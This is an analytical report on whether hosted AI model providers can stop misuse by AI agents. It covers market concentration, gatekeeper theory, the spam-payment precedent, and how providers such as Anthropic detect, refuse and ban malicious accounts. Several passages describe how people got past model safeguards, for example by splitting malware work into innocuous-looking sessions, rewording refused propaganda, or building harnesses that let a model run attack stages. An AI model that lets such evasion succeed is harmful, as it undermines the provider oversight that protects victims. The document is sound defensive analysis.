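# Hosted AI Model Providers as a Point of Control over Misuse by AI Agents

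## Agents and the few companies whose models they run on

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and move records between business systems, and hackers have begun to use them too. Most agents use a hosted model, which stays on a company's servers and which customers reach through an account. The agent sends each step of its work to the model over the internet. The company that develops a hosted model and serves it to customers is its provider. The best-known providers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini).

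This arrangement puts a provider between everything an agent does and its operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent up, gives it its goal and runs it. In principle the provider can read the traffic, refuse a request or close the account. A point of control is a place in the supply chain where someone can stop or limit a use. Whether the provider is a usable one depends first on how agents work and who supplies their models. But some developers publish their models' trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download, and an operator with a copy of such an open-weight model needs no provider.

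### One task, step by step

Suppose the bookkeeper of a small firm wants a list of the customers who have not paid their October invoices and a draft reminder to each of them. The bookkeeper, who is the operator, types this goal into an agent program. This program is ordinary software that runs around the model, and developers call it a harness or scaffold. It puts together a message containing standing instructions, the bookkeeper's goal and a list of available tools, which can open a file, search the mailbox or save a draft email. It sends this message to the provider's servers along with a key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill.

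The model's reply is text in a fixed format that names one tool and its inputs, in this case the file-opening tool and the October spreadsheet. The model cannot open the spreadsheet itself. The harness reads the reply, opens the file on the bookkeeper's computer, adds the contents to the message and sends it all back to the model. The second reply requests a mailbox search for payment notices, so the harness runs the search, adds the results and calls the model a third time. The loop continues through the cases of a customer who paid under a different company name and another who disputes the amount, until the model sends a reply that requests no tool and reports that eleven drafts are ready.

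In the simplest version of this loop, the model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the history each time. Companies measure and bill text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. If the first message is *P* tokens long and every step adds *s* tokens, call number *k* carries *P* + (*k* − 1)*s* tokens, and *n* calls together carry *nP* + *sn*(*n* − 1)/2. With a first message of 5,000 tokens, 1,000 more per step and 30 calls, the provider's servers receive 585,000 tokens in total, although the finished record of the job is only about 35,000 tokens long. Many harnesses reduce the total by summarising or dropping old material.

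OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models through a single account. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that agents often call a model many times for one task, going over their own earlier work dozens or even hundreds of times. Agents' keys sent 79% of the tokens on the platform in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025.

With a hosted model, the agent cannot take its next step without calling the provider, and each call is made under an account. If the provider refuses the seventh call, the harness has no seventh action to carry out and the job stops halfway. The provider also receives an unusually full record, because the calls include the goal, the contents of the files and the result of each action. But the provider sees only what the harness sends. It cannot see the bookkeeper's mailbox, except for the parts that the harness copies into a message, and an operator who writes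 their own harness can split a job into pieces or describe it falsely.

### The supply chain and four ways to obtain a model

Several parties stand between a model's training and its effect on the world. A developer trains the model, and a provider serves it. If the weights are public, a third-party host may serve it instead. Such hosts are companies that serve other developers' open-weight models over the internet. An agent builder writes the harness and often sells it as a finished product, and an operator runs the agent. The agent then acts on services such as a mail system, a shop or a bank's website, which see only the requests that reach them.

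One company can fill several of these places. Anthropic develops Claude, serves it and also builds Claude Code, an agent that works through a computer's command line. In other cases, different parties fill them. The bookkeeper may have bought the agent from a software firm, and that firm may hold the only account with the provider and serve thousands of customers through it.

An operator can get hold of a model in four ways.

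| Way of access | Where the model runs | Account with the provider | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Provider's servers | The operator's or the agent builder's | Hosted |
| Reseller | Provider's servers | One that the reseller controls | Hosted |
| Third-party host | Host's servers | None, though the host has accounts of its own | Open-weight |
| Self-hosting | Hardware that the operator owns or rents | None | Open-weight |

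Calls reach the provider only through a direct account or a reseller, and a reseller's account is not in the user's name. Some intermediaries are legitimate businesses. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRouter as a layer that sends each request to the model the customer picks, out of more than 300 from over 60 companies, so it handles both hosted and open-weight models. Other intermediaries exist to hide the customer. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China (2026) cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had reached American models through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, relays that disguise where a request comes from. The developers did this to collect the models' outputs and copy their abilities.

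Self-hosting a smaller model takes relatively little equipment. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested nine models. Six, from OpenAI and Anthropic, ran through their developers' interfaces. The other three, open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters from Google, IBM and Alibaba, ran on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. To fit them on the card, the researchers stored each parameter in 6 or 8 bits, which loses some precision. The largest open-weight models need a server with several much bigger cards, but an operator can rent one.

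### What the 2025 AI Agent Index found

The most careful public survey of how many agents depend on the three big providers is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, which documented 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They began with 95 candidates, found by using language models to search, and checked the list against earlier catalogues and with two experts on the Chinese market.

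To be included, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, make changes to its environment and handle loosely specified instructions. It also had to meet at least one of three tests of significance: heavy public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to certain industry safety bodies or commitments. Finally, it had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. Twelve of the qualifying agents were chat applications, five worked through a web browser and thirteen automated business processes.

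Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 entries in all. To keep the coding consistent, each researcher handled particular fields across all the agents. A second person reviewed every entry, and only 37 needed discussion to settle. The researchers relied on public documents and ran no tests of their own. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, and four of the thirty sent substantive comments.

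Staufer and colleagues report that almost all the agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that this holds outside the Chinese products. Ten of the thirty agents come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which would be expected to use their own models, and five come from Chinese companies, which also run their own. The finding is most informative about the other fifteen, from firms such as Salesforce, SAP, Perplexity and Zapier, which could have chosen other suppliers but for the most part chose the same three. However, nine of the thirty agents, mostly business products, let the customer choose between providers.

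Leon Staufer, who led the Index, told the University of Cambridge that a price change, an outage or a decline in safety at one model could affect hundreds of agents. He added that the same dependence "creates opportunities for safety evaluations and monitoring". This is the basic argument for treating model providers as a point of control, though the researchers were studying transparency rather than misuse.

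They also found that responsibility for an agent is split across the supply chain, to the point where "no single entity bears clear responsibility", which complicates the case for treating model providers as a point of control. For example, HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-management software, lets its business customers assemble agents by filling in templates. HubSpot selects the model, always one of OpenAI's. The customer decides what the agent is for and whether a person must approve its actions. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. OpenAI supplies the model, but HubSpot and the customer decide the final form of the product.

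ChatGPT Agent is at the other end of the range. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness, and the agent works inside a hosted virtual computer, so OpenAI can see much of what it does. A provider that also builds the agent is much better placed to notice misuse than one that only answers calls from another company's product. An agent builder that depends on another company's model, as HubSpot does, cannot coordinate safety from the model to the finished product the way OpenAI can.

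The sample has a serious gap for studying misuse, because its entry rules select popular, polished, general-purpose products. A tool for breaking into networks is specialised, often private and usually demands some skill, so it would fail several of those rules. So would an agent that a criminal group or an intelligence service had written for itself. The House Homeland Security Committee describes one such case from the autumn of 2026, in which an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for probing networks, running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One case is weak evidence of what criminals generally choose, but it illustrates that well-known products' dependence on a few companies' models may not extend to the tools criminals use.

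### Whether the concentration is holding

The Index is also almost a year old, and the market has changed since. One reason is routing software, which sits between the harness and the models and picks a model for each call according to price, difficulty or availability. The investment research firm Sacra, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, divides the routing market into open marketplaces such as OpenRouter, public gateways such as the web-hosting company Vercel's, and gateways that large companies keep behind their own firewalls.

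With a router in place, a company can switch models by changing its settings. The food-delivery company DoorDash gives its simpler work to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, and keeps Anthropic's Claude Fable for the hardest jobs, according to the Financial Times, as cited in 华侨网's Chinese-language article *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026). The article also reports that Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, switched entirely from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's and, according to its founder, saved millions of dollars.

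Routing also makes it less damaging for a customer when a provider cuts it off. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it would stop giving the coding tool Cursor access to its models. Jason Rebholz, in *All Agent Harnesses Will Be Multi-Model*, judged that Cursor would survive because it supports many other models. Rebholz's company sells security monitoring for agents, so he has a reason to stress how scattered they are becoming, but his inference is sound, because an agent builder with several suppliers can lose one and keep working.

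Current usage figures come mostly from the routers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that closed models from outside China handled about 70% of the tokens on OpenRouter over the year to November 2025. Open-weight models reached roughly a third by the end of that period, and the researchers judged that the balance had settled near 30%, but it has since shifted. In the week to 22 November 2026, the platform handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion of them (53%), and the three American models handled 19 trillion (9%). The rest went to lower-ranked models, so these percentages are minimums for each country's total share.

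Chinese and open-weight models largely overlap on OpenRouter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists eight open-weight models among the platform's ten busiest in August, seven of them Chinese. US companies are part of the shift. Chinese models handled about 58% of the tokens these companies sent through OpenRouter in July, up from less than 10% in early 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. Open-weight models also gained share on Vercel's gateway, from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June and 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

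None of these numbers measures market share. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's data exclude requests that customers send directly to a provider, through a cloud platform or to their own machines, as well as the use of consumer apps. A company content with Claude has little need for a router, so routers' customers are disproportionately those who like to switch models.

Surveys of businesses give different results. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed nearly 400 people in charge of AI at US companies. 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) reports that open-weight models took 19% of tokens but only 4% of spending on models, and that 89% of the open-weight spending went to Chinese models. If the 19% and the 4% describe the same purchases, an open-weight token cost these companies (4/19) ÷ (96/81), or about 18% as much as a hosted one. That price difference alone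 would explain much of the gap between token counts and dollar counts.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but the results of its developer survey match Menlo's in one respect. Open models reach production, meaning live use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, even though more developers use them (about 79% use open models and 71% use closed ones, with half using both). Developers most often named the cost of computing hardware as the obstacle, followed by worries about security and compliance.

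The three big providers have kept most of the business the Index found they had when it is measured by spending, but they have lost much of it when it is measured by volume on the routers. The volume figures are more troubling for control over misuse, because a blocked operator needs only a substitute that works, and a large share of routed work already runs on other suppliers' models. Some supervision of this work is still possible. A call to DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, for example, runs on some company's servers under some account, and that company could refuse it. The router counts do not include self-hosted use.

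The joint House report of November 2026 gives some evidence about that hidden part. Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote it after opening an inquiry in April and obtaining documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. They found that the models appeal to users because they are cheap, can be freely customised and perform nearly as well as the best models.

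IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency report, gives details of the three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash uses 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. It estimated that it would need six months to replace one that is embedded in a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one, so this use would not appear in the developers' sales figures.

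The chairs set out to warn against dependence on China, and they investigated three companies that were already using Chinese models. These cases can show how businesses adopt the models, but not how many do. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts twelve recommendations in the report, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an "AI bill of materials" that would list a product's models for buyers.

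The case for such a label rests partly on Anysphere, which built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Chinese open-weight model from Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. Customers had no way of knowing this until an independent developer identified the base model. Because they used Composer 2 through Anysphere accounts, the American software company, rather than Moonshot, was in a position to monitor them or refuse them service.

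## What makes an intermediary a usable point of control

A few companies supply the hosted models behind most well-known agents, but a large market share is not enough to let a company stop misuse. The company must also be able to tell which users are misusing its models, and those users must not be able to switch to something that works just as well. Legal scholars and political scientists have long studied when an intermediary can obstruct wrongdoers, and a group of computer scientists measured this for the banks that handled payments for spam.

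### Control, liability and accountability

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats control as a wider idea than accountability. Control means having power over someone, and it includes orders, financial incentives and laws that shape conduct in advance. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

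The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, but Bovens holds that an actor who faces no possible consequences is only supplying information. Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. A provider that closes a thousand accounts and publishes the number has exercised control and been open about it, but it is accountable only if another body can ask why it closed those accounts and left others open, and can impose consequences if the answer is inadequate.

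Liability is legal exposure to damages or punishment. It differs from accountability because a company can be liable without being asked for its reasons, and a parliamentary committee can hold a company accountable without having the power to fine it.

A point of control becomes an accountability point when the provider holding it can trace a use to an operator and someone can make the provider answer for acting or failing to act. A provider can meet either condition without the other. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article, describes a form of regulation in which firms must reserve the right to inspect other firms and punish the violations they find. It warns that a poor design would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". A provider's power to ban customers would fit that description if nobody could review the bans.

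Bovens uses the term "the problem of many hands" for a difficulty with public bodies in the European Union, where outsiders often cannot tell which official contributed what to a decision. Courts often deal with this by holding the whole organisation to account. This helps less with agents such as those built through HubSpot, because the contributors belong to different organisations.

### When a gatekeeper is likely to succeed

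Lawyers call an intermediary that can block misconduct a gatekeeper. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) traces the word to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who used it in 1947 for the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the dinner table. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), the most influential legal treatment, defines gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can refuse to sign a fraudulent company's accounts.

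The article gives four conditions for success:

- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can practicably impose on wrongdoers do not deter it.
- Gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to step in.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

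These conditions set out when the law should require an intermediary to act as a gatekeeper. A provider that polices its customers for its own reasons fails the condition about missing incentives, but it may still be a good point of control. The condition about market alternatives is the hard one for hosted models to meet, because the provider's refusal must be effective even against an operator who is free to go elsewhere.

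Laidlaw objects that the older theory treats the people a gatekeeper controls only as possible wrongdoers and neglects their rights. The objection also applies to model providers. A security researcher testing a client's network may send much the same requests as an attacker, and if a provider blocks both, a count of blocked attackers omits the harm to the researcher.

### Prevention, delay and tracing

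A point of control can be useful in three ways. It can prevent misuse, so that the operator gives up. It can delay misuse or make it more expensive, so that the operator carries on with fewer victims or a smaller profit. Or it can help someone trace misuse to the person behind it, either during the misuse or afterwards.

An intermediary must be able to see traffic to trace misuse, and must have the power to refuse it to prevent or delay misuse. Farrell and Newman (2019) draw a similar distinction for relations between states in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that economic networks concentrate power in a few hubs, which some states can use to gather information (the "panopticon effect") or to shut adversaries out (the "chokepoint effect"). They tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. To exploit a hub in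 either way, they say, a state needs effective jurisdiction over it and suitable institutions and norms at home.

Watching an account to trace its operator can conflict with closing it to prevent further misuse. A provider that closes an account at the first sign of fraud may protect the next victim, but it also warns the operator and stops collecting evidence. If it waits, it learns more about the operator, but the fraud continues.

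### The banks behind spam

The best-measured case of an intermediary cutting off wrongdoers comes from the fight against spam advertising medicines, counterfeit software and fake luxury goods. Independent spammers sent the messages. Sponsors known as affiliate programmes ran the shops, took payments, arranged delivery and paid the spammers commission.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find which of the services behind this trade had the fewest alternatives. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, which they got from anti-spam companies and from spam-sending malware running on their own machines. One program visited the sites as a customer would, and another grouped pages that looked alike. The researchers then matched the groups to 45 affiliate programmes, which together used 69,002 domains.

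Finally, they tried to place 120 orders, each with its own prepaid Visa card, and 76 were authorised. The card issuer gave them the transaction records, which named each seller's bank. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume. They calculated this figure by assuming that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, which was true of their purchases with two exceptions.

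Banks were harder for spammers to replace than domains or web hosts. Domain registration was also concentrated, and one Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer could replace a domain for under a dollar, and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia, which could serve as web hosts, cost $5 to $10. Levchenko and colleagues could not find anyone who would open a merchant account, the kind of bank account that accepts card payments, in less than five days. There are thousands of banks, but few would knowingly take such customers. During four more months of purchases, many programmes changed banks, and all but one of the banks they moved to were already on the researchers' list.

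This made a good case for attacking the payments, but nobody had yet measured the effect of an attack. A wave of complaints from brand owners, starting in November 2011, gave researchers a chance to do so. A brand owner would buy from a shop, and the card network would use the transaction to identify the seller's bank and demand that it act, under threat of fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, obtained the details of about 170 complaints and compared them with their own purchases. Over two years they had attempted 676 orders with 40 programmes, and 429 had gone through.

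In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. The researchers then looked at what happened when they next ordered from the same programme. For comparison, they did the same for accounts that had stopped being used without a complaint.

| Next order from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
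| Went through at another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints drove sellers to other banks far more often than they stopped them from selling. This movement of a blocked operator to a substitute is called displacement. Orders stopped succeeding only about three percentage points more often after accounts with complaints than after accounts without them. The rate was higher with complaints among sellers of counterfeit software, at 6 of 16 accounts (38%) compared with 8 of 44 without (18%). Among pharmacies it was lower, at 4 of 32 with complaints (13%) compared with 26 of 141 without (18%), so there is no sign that complaints put pharmacies out of business.

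Sixteen accounts is a small number, and a refused order did not always mean that the seller had no bank, because some sellers had learned to spot undercover buyers. However, messages among the sellers support the result for software. In late November 2011 the programme OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon reported that all such programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the success to the campaign's persistence in pursuing every software programme and then each new account the programmes opened, which left even a bank that specialised in risky customers with no reason to take one on.

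The complaints mainly raised the pharmacies' costs. Banks that took such customers commonly held back 10% of the customers' revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a seller who lost an account was likely to lose this money too, often more than $1 million. The programme PharmCash lost its accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia, opened a new account at each bank, lost those to another round of complaints and moved to two Chinese banks.

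Sellers also adapted in ways that made them harder to catch:

- **Screening customers.** Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned buyers to confirm orders, and some asked for a scan of a driving licence. This hindered undercover buyers but also drove off real ones. One spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were now being completed.
- **Removing the complainant's goods.** Only the owner of a brand could complain about it, so two software programmes dropped the complaining company's products and kept selling everyone else's. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent.
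- **Lying to the bank.** In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code. After Visa singled out those codes, the proportion with a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics, rose to nearly 70%. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency.
- **Other ways to pay.** Software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, by all accounts without success.

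A later case involving payment methods supports the same conclusion. Customers paid VDOS to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. When researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, VDOS turned to Bitcoin. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, examined its leaked database and found that customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

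These results apply only partly to hosted models. A spam pharmacy depended on customers who had credit cards and did not want to learn another way to pay. At one large online pharmacy, cards brought in over 95% of revenue. Someone who uses an agent to break into a network has no such customers to keep and can use any model that does the job. Investigators could also identify a seller's bank from outside by placing an order, which cost a few tens of dollars. The victim of an agent usually sees only its actions and cannot tell which model it runs on. Finally, card networks could fine the banks or bar them from issuing merchant accounts. No equivalent body sits above model providers, and any duties they have come from the law.

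### The argument in six premises

The case for hosted models as a point of control over misuse rests on six premises:

1. Capable agents depend on hosted models.
2. The providers are few.
3. Providers can recognise misuse.
4. Exclusion lasts, so that a banned operator cannot simply come back.
5. Substitutes are clearly worse.
6. Providers are willing or obliged to act.

If all six premises are true, a provider can notice an operator who is doing harm and shut them out, and the operator has no comparable alternative. Each premise can also be partly true. The first two, for example, are truer of popular business agents than of criminals' tools or the traffic on model routers. The table shows what remains of each use when one premise is false and the others are true.

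| False premise | Prevention | Delay or added cost | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dependence on hosted models | Fails | Fails | Fails, because the provider receives no calls |
| 2. Few providers | Fails unless they coordinate | Shrinks to the trouble of moving from one to the next | Survives, but in fragments |
| 3. Recognisable misuse | Fails | Fails, apart from hurdles that all customers face | Needs a lead from outside |
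| 4. Lasting exclusion | Fails | Shrinks to the price of a new account | Weakens with each new false identity |
| 5. Worse substitutes | Fails | Fails | Survives until the operator leaves |
| 6. Willing or obliged providers | Fails | Fails | Fails, because the records go unused |

Prevention is the most fragile of the three uses because it needs all six premises to be true. If each had a 90% chance of being true of a given operator, independently of the others, all six would be true only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Tracing can still work when some premises are false, but it also requires that the account lead to a real person. A provider that accepts a false name and a stolen card may have a complete record of a crime without knowing who committed it.

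Lasting exclusion and inferior substitutes also limit each other's effect. A banned operator can get back in at a loss *R*, switch to a substitute at a loss *S*, or give up and lose *W*, the value of the remaining work. A rational operator chooses the smallest loss, so the ban sets them back by min(*R*, *S*, *W*). It prevents the misuse only if *W* is the smallest.

Suppose a fraud is worth $50,000 to an operator who uses a hosted model. If the provider bans the operator, they can buy a new account for $200 or switch to the best substitute model, which would spoil enough attempts to cost them $5,000. They buy the account, so the ban costs them $200. If stricter identity checks raise the price of a new account to $20,000, the operator switches models instead and loses $5,000. Even stricter checks would not increase that loss, because the operator can still switch. To end the fraud, both options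 would have to cost more than $50,000.

The same reasoning applies to spam sellers. A pharmacy could lose a great deal by changing banks and still prefer that to closing. The campaign against counterfeit software made sellers take that loss again with every new account, until the remaining business was no longer worth it for many of them.

### Three imagined markets

A company that served every capable model could not stop a fraud it did not know about, even if its customers had no substitute and its bans lasted. If encryption hid all the text from the company, it would see only who pays, when, and how many tokens they use.

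The company can act against misuse once somebody else supplies the knowledge it lacks. If the police seize a fraudster's computer and find the key that the harness sent with each call, the company can look up the account and close it, so the fraudster loses that access to a capable model. This is too late to stop the first fraud but may prevent another. The campaign against spam divided the work in a similar way, with brand owners finding the shops and card networks using their power over the banks. A provider that can detect little misuse itself can still be useful if victims and investigators can reach it and it keeps records that link keys to people.

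A provider might recognise every misuse at once and ban the operator for good. But if anyone can download an equally good model and run it at no cost, *S* is zero and the operator loses nothing from the ban. Better detection and stricter identity checks do not help in this case.

The provider can still trace operators who have not left, so it keeps the panopticon effect even without the chokepoint effect. It may do more good by quietly reporting these operators than by banning them. Those it traces will mostly be careless or ignorant, because careful operators will move to the rival before they start. There may be many who stay, since even a rival that is perfect on paper draws away only the people who are prepared to use it. VDOS's customers could have paid in Bitcoin, but most of those who were used to regulated payments did not take it up.

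Ten providers, none with a large market share, could use a common ban list, so that an operator banned by one is banned by all. If a provider needs to see 20 fraudulent jobs, on average, before it recognises an operator, the operator could complete about 200 jobs across the ten providers without the list, but only about 20 with it. Coordination can therefore provide most of the control that a monopoly would, so the providers do not strictly have to be few.

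The list has weaknesses that a monopolist would not have. It works only if its entries reliably identify operators, since an entry for a discarded email address stops nobody. If an eleventh provider doesn't join, every banned operator can switch to it. An operator can also split a job among the ten providers so that each sees only a harmless piece. Because the providers share bans but not traffic, none of them learns enough to add the operator to the list.

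This last problem also arises in securities offerings, where banks, lawyers and auditors each check a part of the deal. *Multiple Gatekeepers* finds that this fragmentation leaves gaps in American securities law and proposes reforms to make the gatekeepers cooperate. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) explains another proposal, by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, which borrows from the rules against money laundering and would have gatekeepers report to regulators. If the ten providers had to report suspicious fragments to one regulator, that regulator could put the fragments together.

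A common list also makes mistakes more harmful. If one provider bans a security researcher by mistake, the researcher can go to another, but a mistaken entry on the list cuts off access to all ten. Only one of those companies examined the case, and it cannot change the others' decisions. Unless somebody is responsible for the whole list, the researcher has no one to appeal to.

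## What a provider can see and do about misuse

The third premise in the case for hosted models is that providers can recognise misuse. A provider receives the text of every call, which is far more information than card networks had about spam pharmacies. But it has to find a few criminals among millions of customers, and many honest customers send similar text. Much of the public evidence on how this works comes from one company, Anthropic. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from dating fraud to weapons software.

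### How a provider finds misuse

A provider has some evidence about a customer before the first request. A new account comes with an email address, a means of payment and a network address. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran, so people there who want Claude have to hide where they are, and they leave similar traces, such as a randomly generated email address, a rented American server or a connection that banned accounts have also used. These traces are evidence of concealment but not of harm, since a student in Tehran who wants help with an essay leaves them too. They also don't reveal a thief using somebody else's key, because the account belongs to a real customer. Anthropic describes extortionists who ran attacks for about three weeks using a key they had stolen from a victim.

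The next layer is classifiers, programs that score text for signs of a particular harm. A provider can run one on the request before the model answers and another on the answer before it goes out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Blunt requests are the easiest to stop. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less well once the developer broke the work into ordinary-looking web development and spread it over later, smaller sessions. In another case, a Turkish company was building a network of about a thousand fake accounts to influence Malaysian politics. When Claude identified a document from the company as political defamation and objected, the company proposed milder wording and carried on.

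Classifiers also flag innocent sessions, and when misuse is rare, these false flags can far outnumber the correct ones. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier flags 95% of malicious sessions and 1% of innocent ones. If 10 million accounts each run one session, the classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 malicious accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A provider might block a request because of such a flag, but it would need stronger evidence to close an account.

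The evidence improves quickly if the provider can count flags over time. Each flag multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 0.95/0.01, or 95, so three flags in three sessions turn odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 86 to 1. This assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, which they often are not. For example, a security tester may set off the same classifier every working day.

A person usually has to review a case before the provider takes drastic action. Anthropic's investigators read stored conversations, link accounts that share infrastructure and compare what they find with the public web. Operators often reveal who they are. Staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies, for example, used foreign phone numbers and disguised connections to reach Claude, but then told it where they worked and what their jobs were. OpenAI has described a similar process in which automated systems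 watch for serious misuse and the gravest risks, such as a threat to someone's life, may go to a human reviewer.

Some investigations begin with a tip from outside. Anthropic detected seven of the nine influence operations in the September report on its own and learned of the other two from tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The other tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed that users it had already acted against in Kenya were active again.

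### What a provider can do about it

The mildest response is to refuse a single request. A provider can also pass the request to a weaker model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set up classifiers that could block questions about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. If attackers are even roughly as rare as in the example above, nearly all the users affected were innocent.

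Anthropic's systems can require proof of identity from an account that shows signs of reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and the company bans accounts that fail to provide it. A ban often extends to the whole organisation behind the account, though the operator may soon regain access.

A provider can also warn people and companies that are able to act where it cannot. After banning the extortionists, Anthropic contacted their victims, the authorities and other companies. It also gave details of a network of fraudulent dating apps to Apple and Google, which could remove the apps from their stores, and to the other AI developers whose models the fraudsters were using. A warning can achieve more than a ban because it can still help if the attacker switches to another model. For example, a victim who learns of a break-in can change the stolen passwords.

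Finally, a provider can keep its strongest models for customers it has vetted. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos only to approved partners. The company's Cyber Verification Program lets network defenders keep using Claude for work that would look like an attack if an unvetted customer did it.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), all on Anthropic's staff, tried to work out which cyber attackers deserve the most attention. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, they analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts banned in that year, chosen because the researchers had enough detail to say what the attacker had been doing.

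They wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched every action in it to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques that the non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 stages in the catalogue. Most of the activity was preparation:

- 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware.
- 65% used it to disguise files or code.
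- 56% used it to collect data from a computer.
- 55% used it to weaken a target's defences.
- 6.5% (54 accounts) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network they had already entered.

The researchers then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the actor seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. They added these instead of multiplying them so that an account with no known victim could still score highly. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Requests to develop attack tools became somewhat less common, while requests that only make sense inside a victim's network became more common. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

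Lateral movement was the best marker of a dangerous account. The 54 accounts that used it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The attacker's technical skill and the number of different techniques, which analysts traditionally look at, were of little use. Their correlations with the rest of the score were 0.28 and 0.27, so each accounted for only 7% or 8% of the variation. It also made no difference whether attackers worked through the chat window, the programming interface or Claude Code, which 80% of them used.

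The highest-scoring account came from a state-linked spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, so a provider that ranked accounts by number of techniques would not have put it first. It stood out because its operators had built a harness that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack and make many of the decisions itself.

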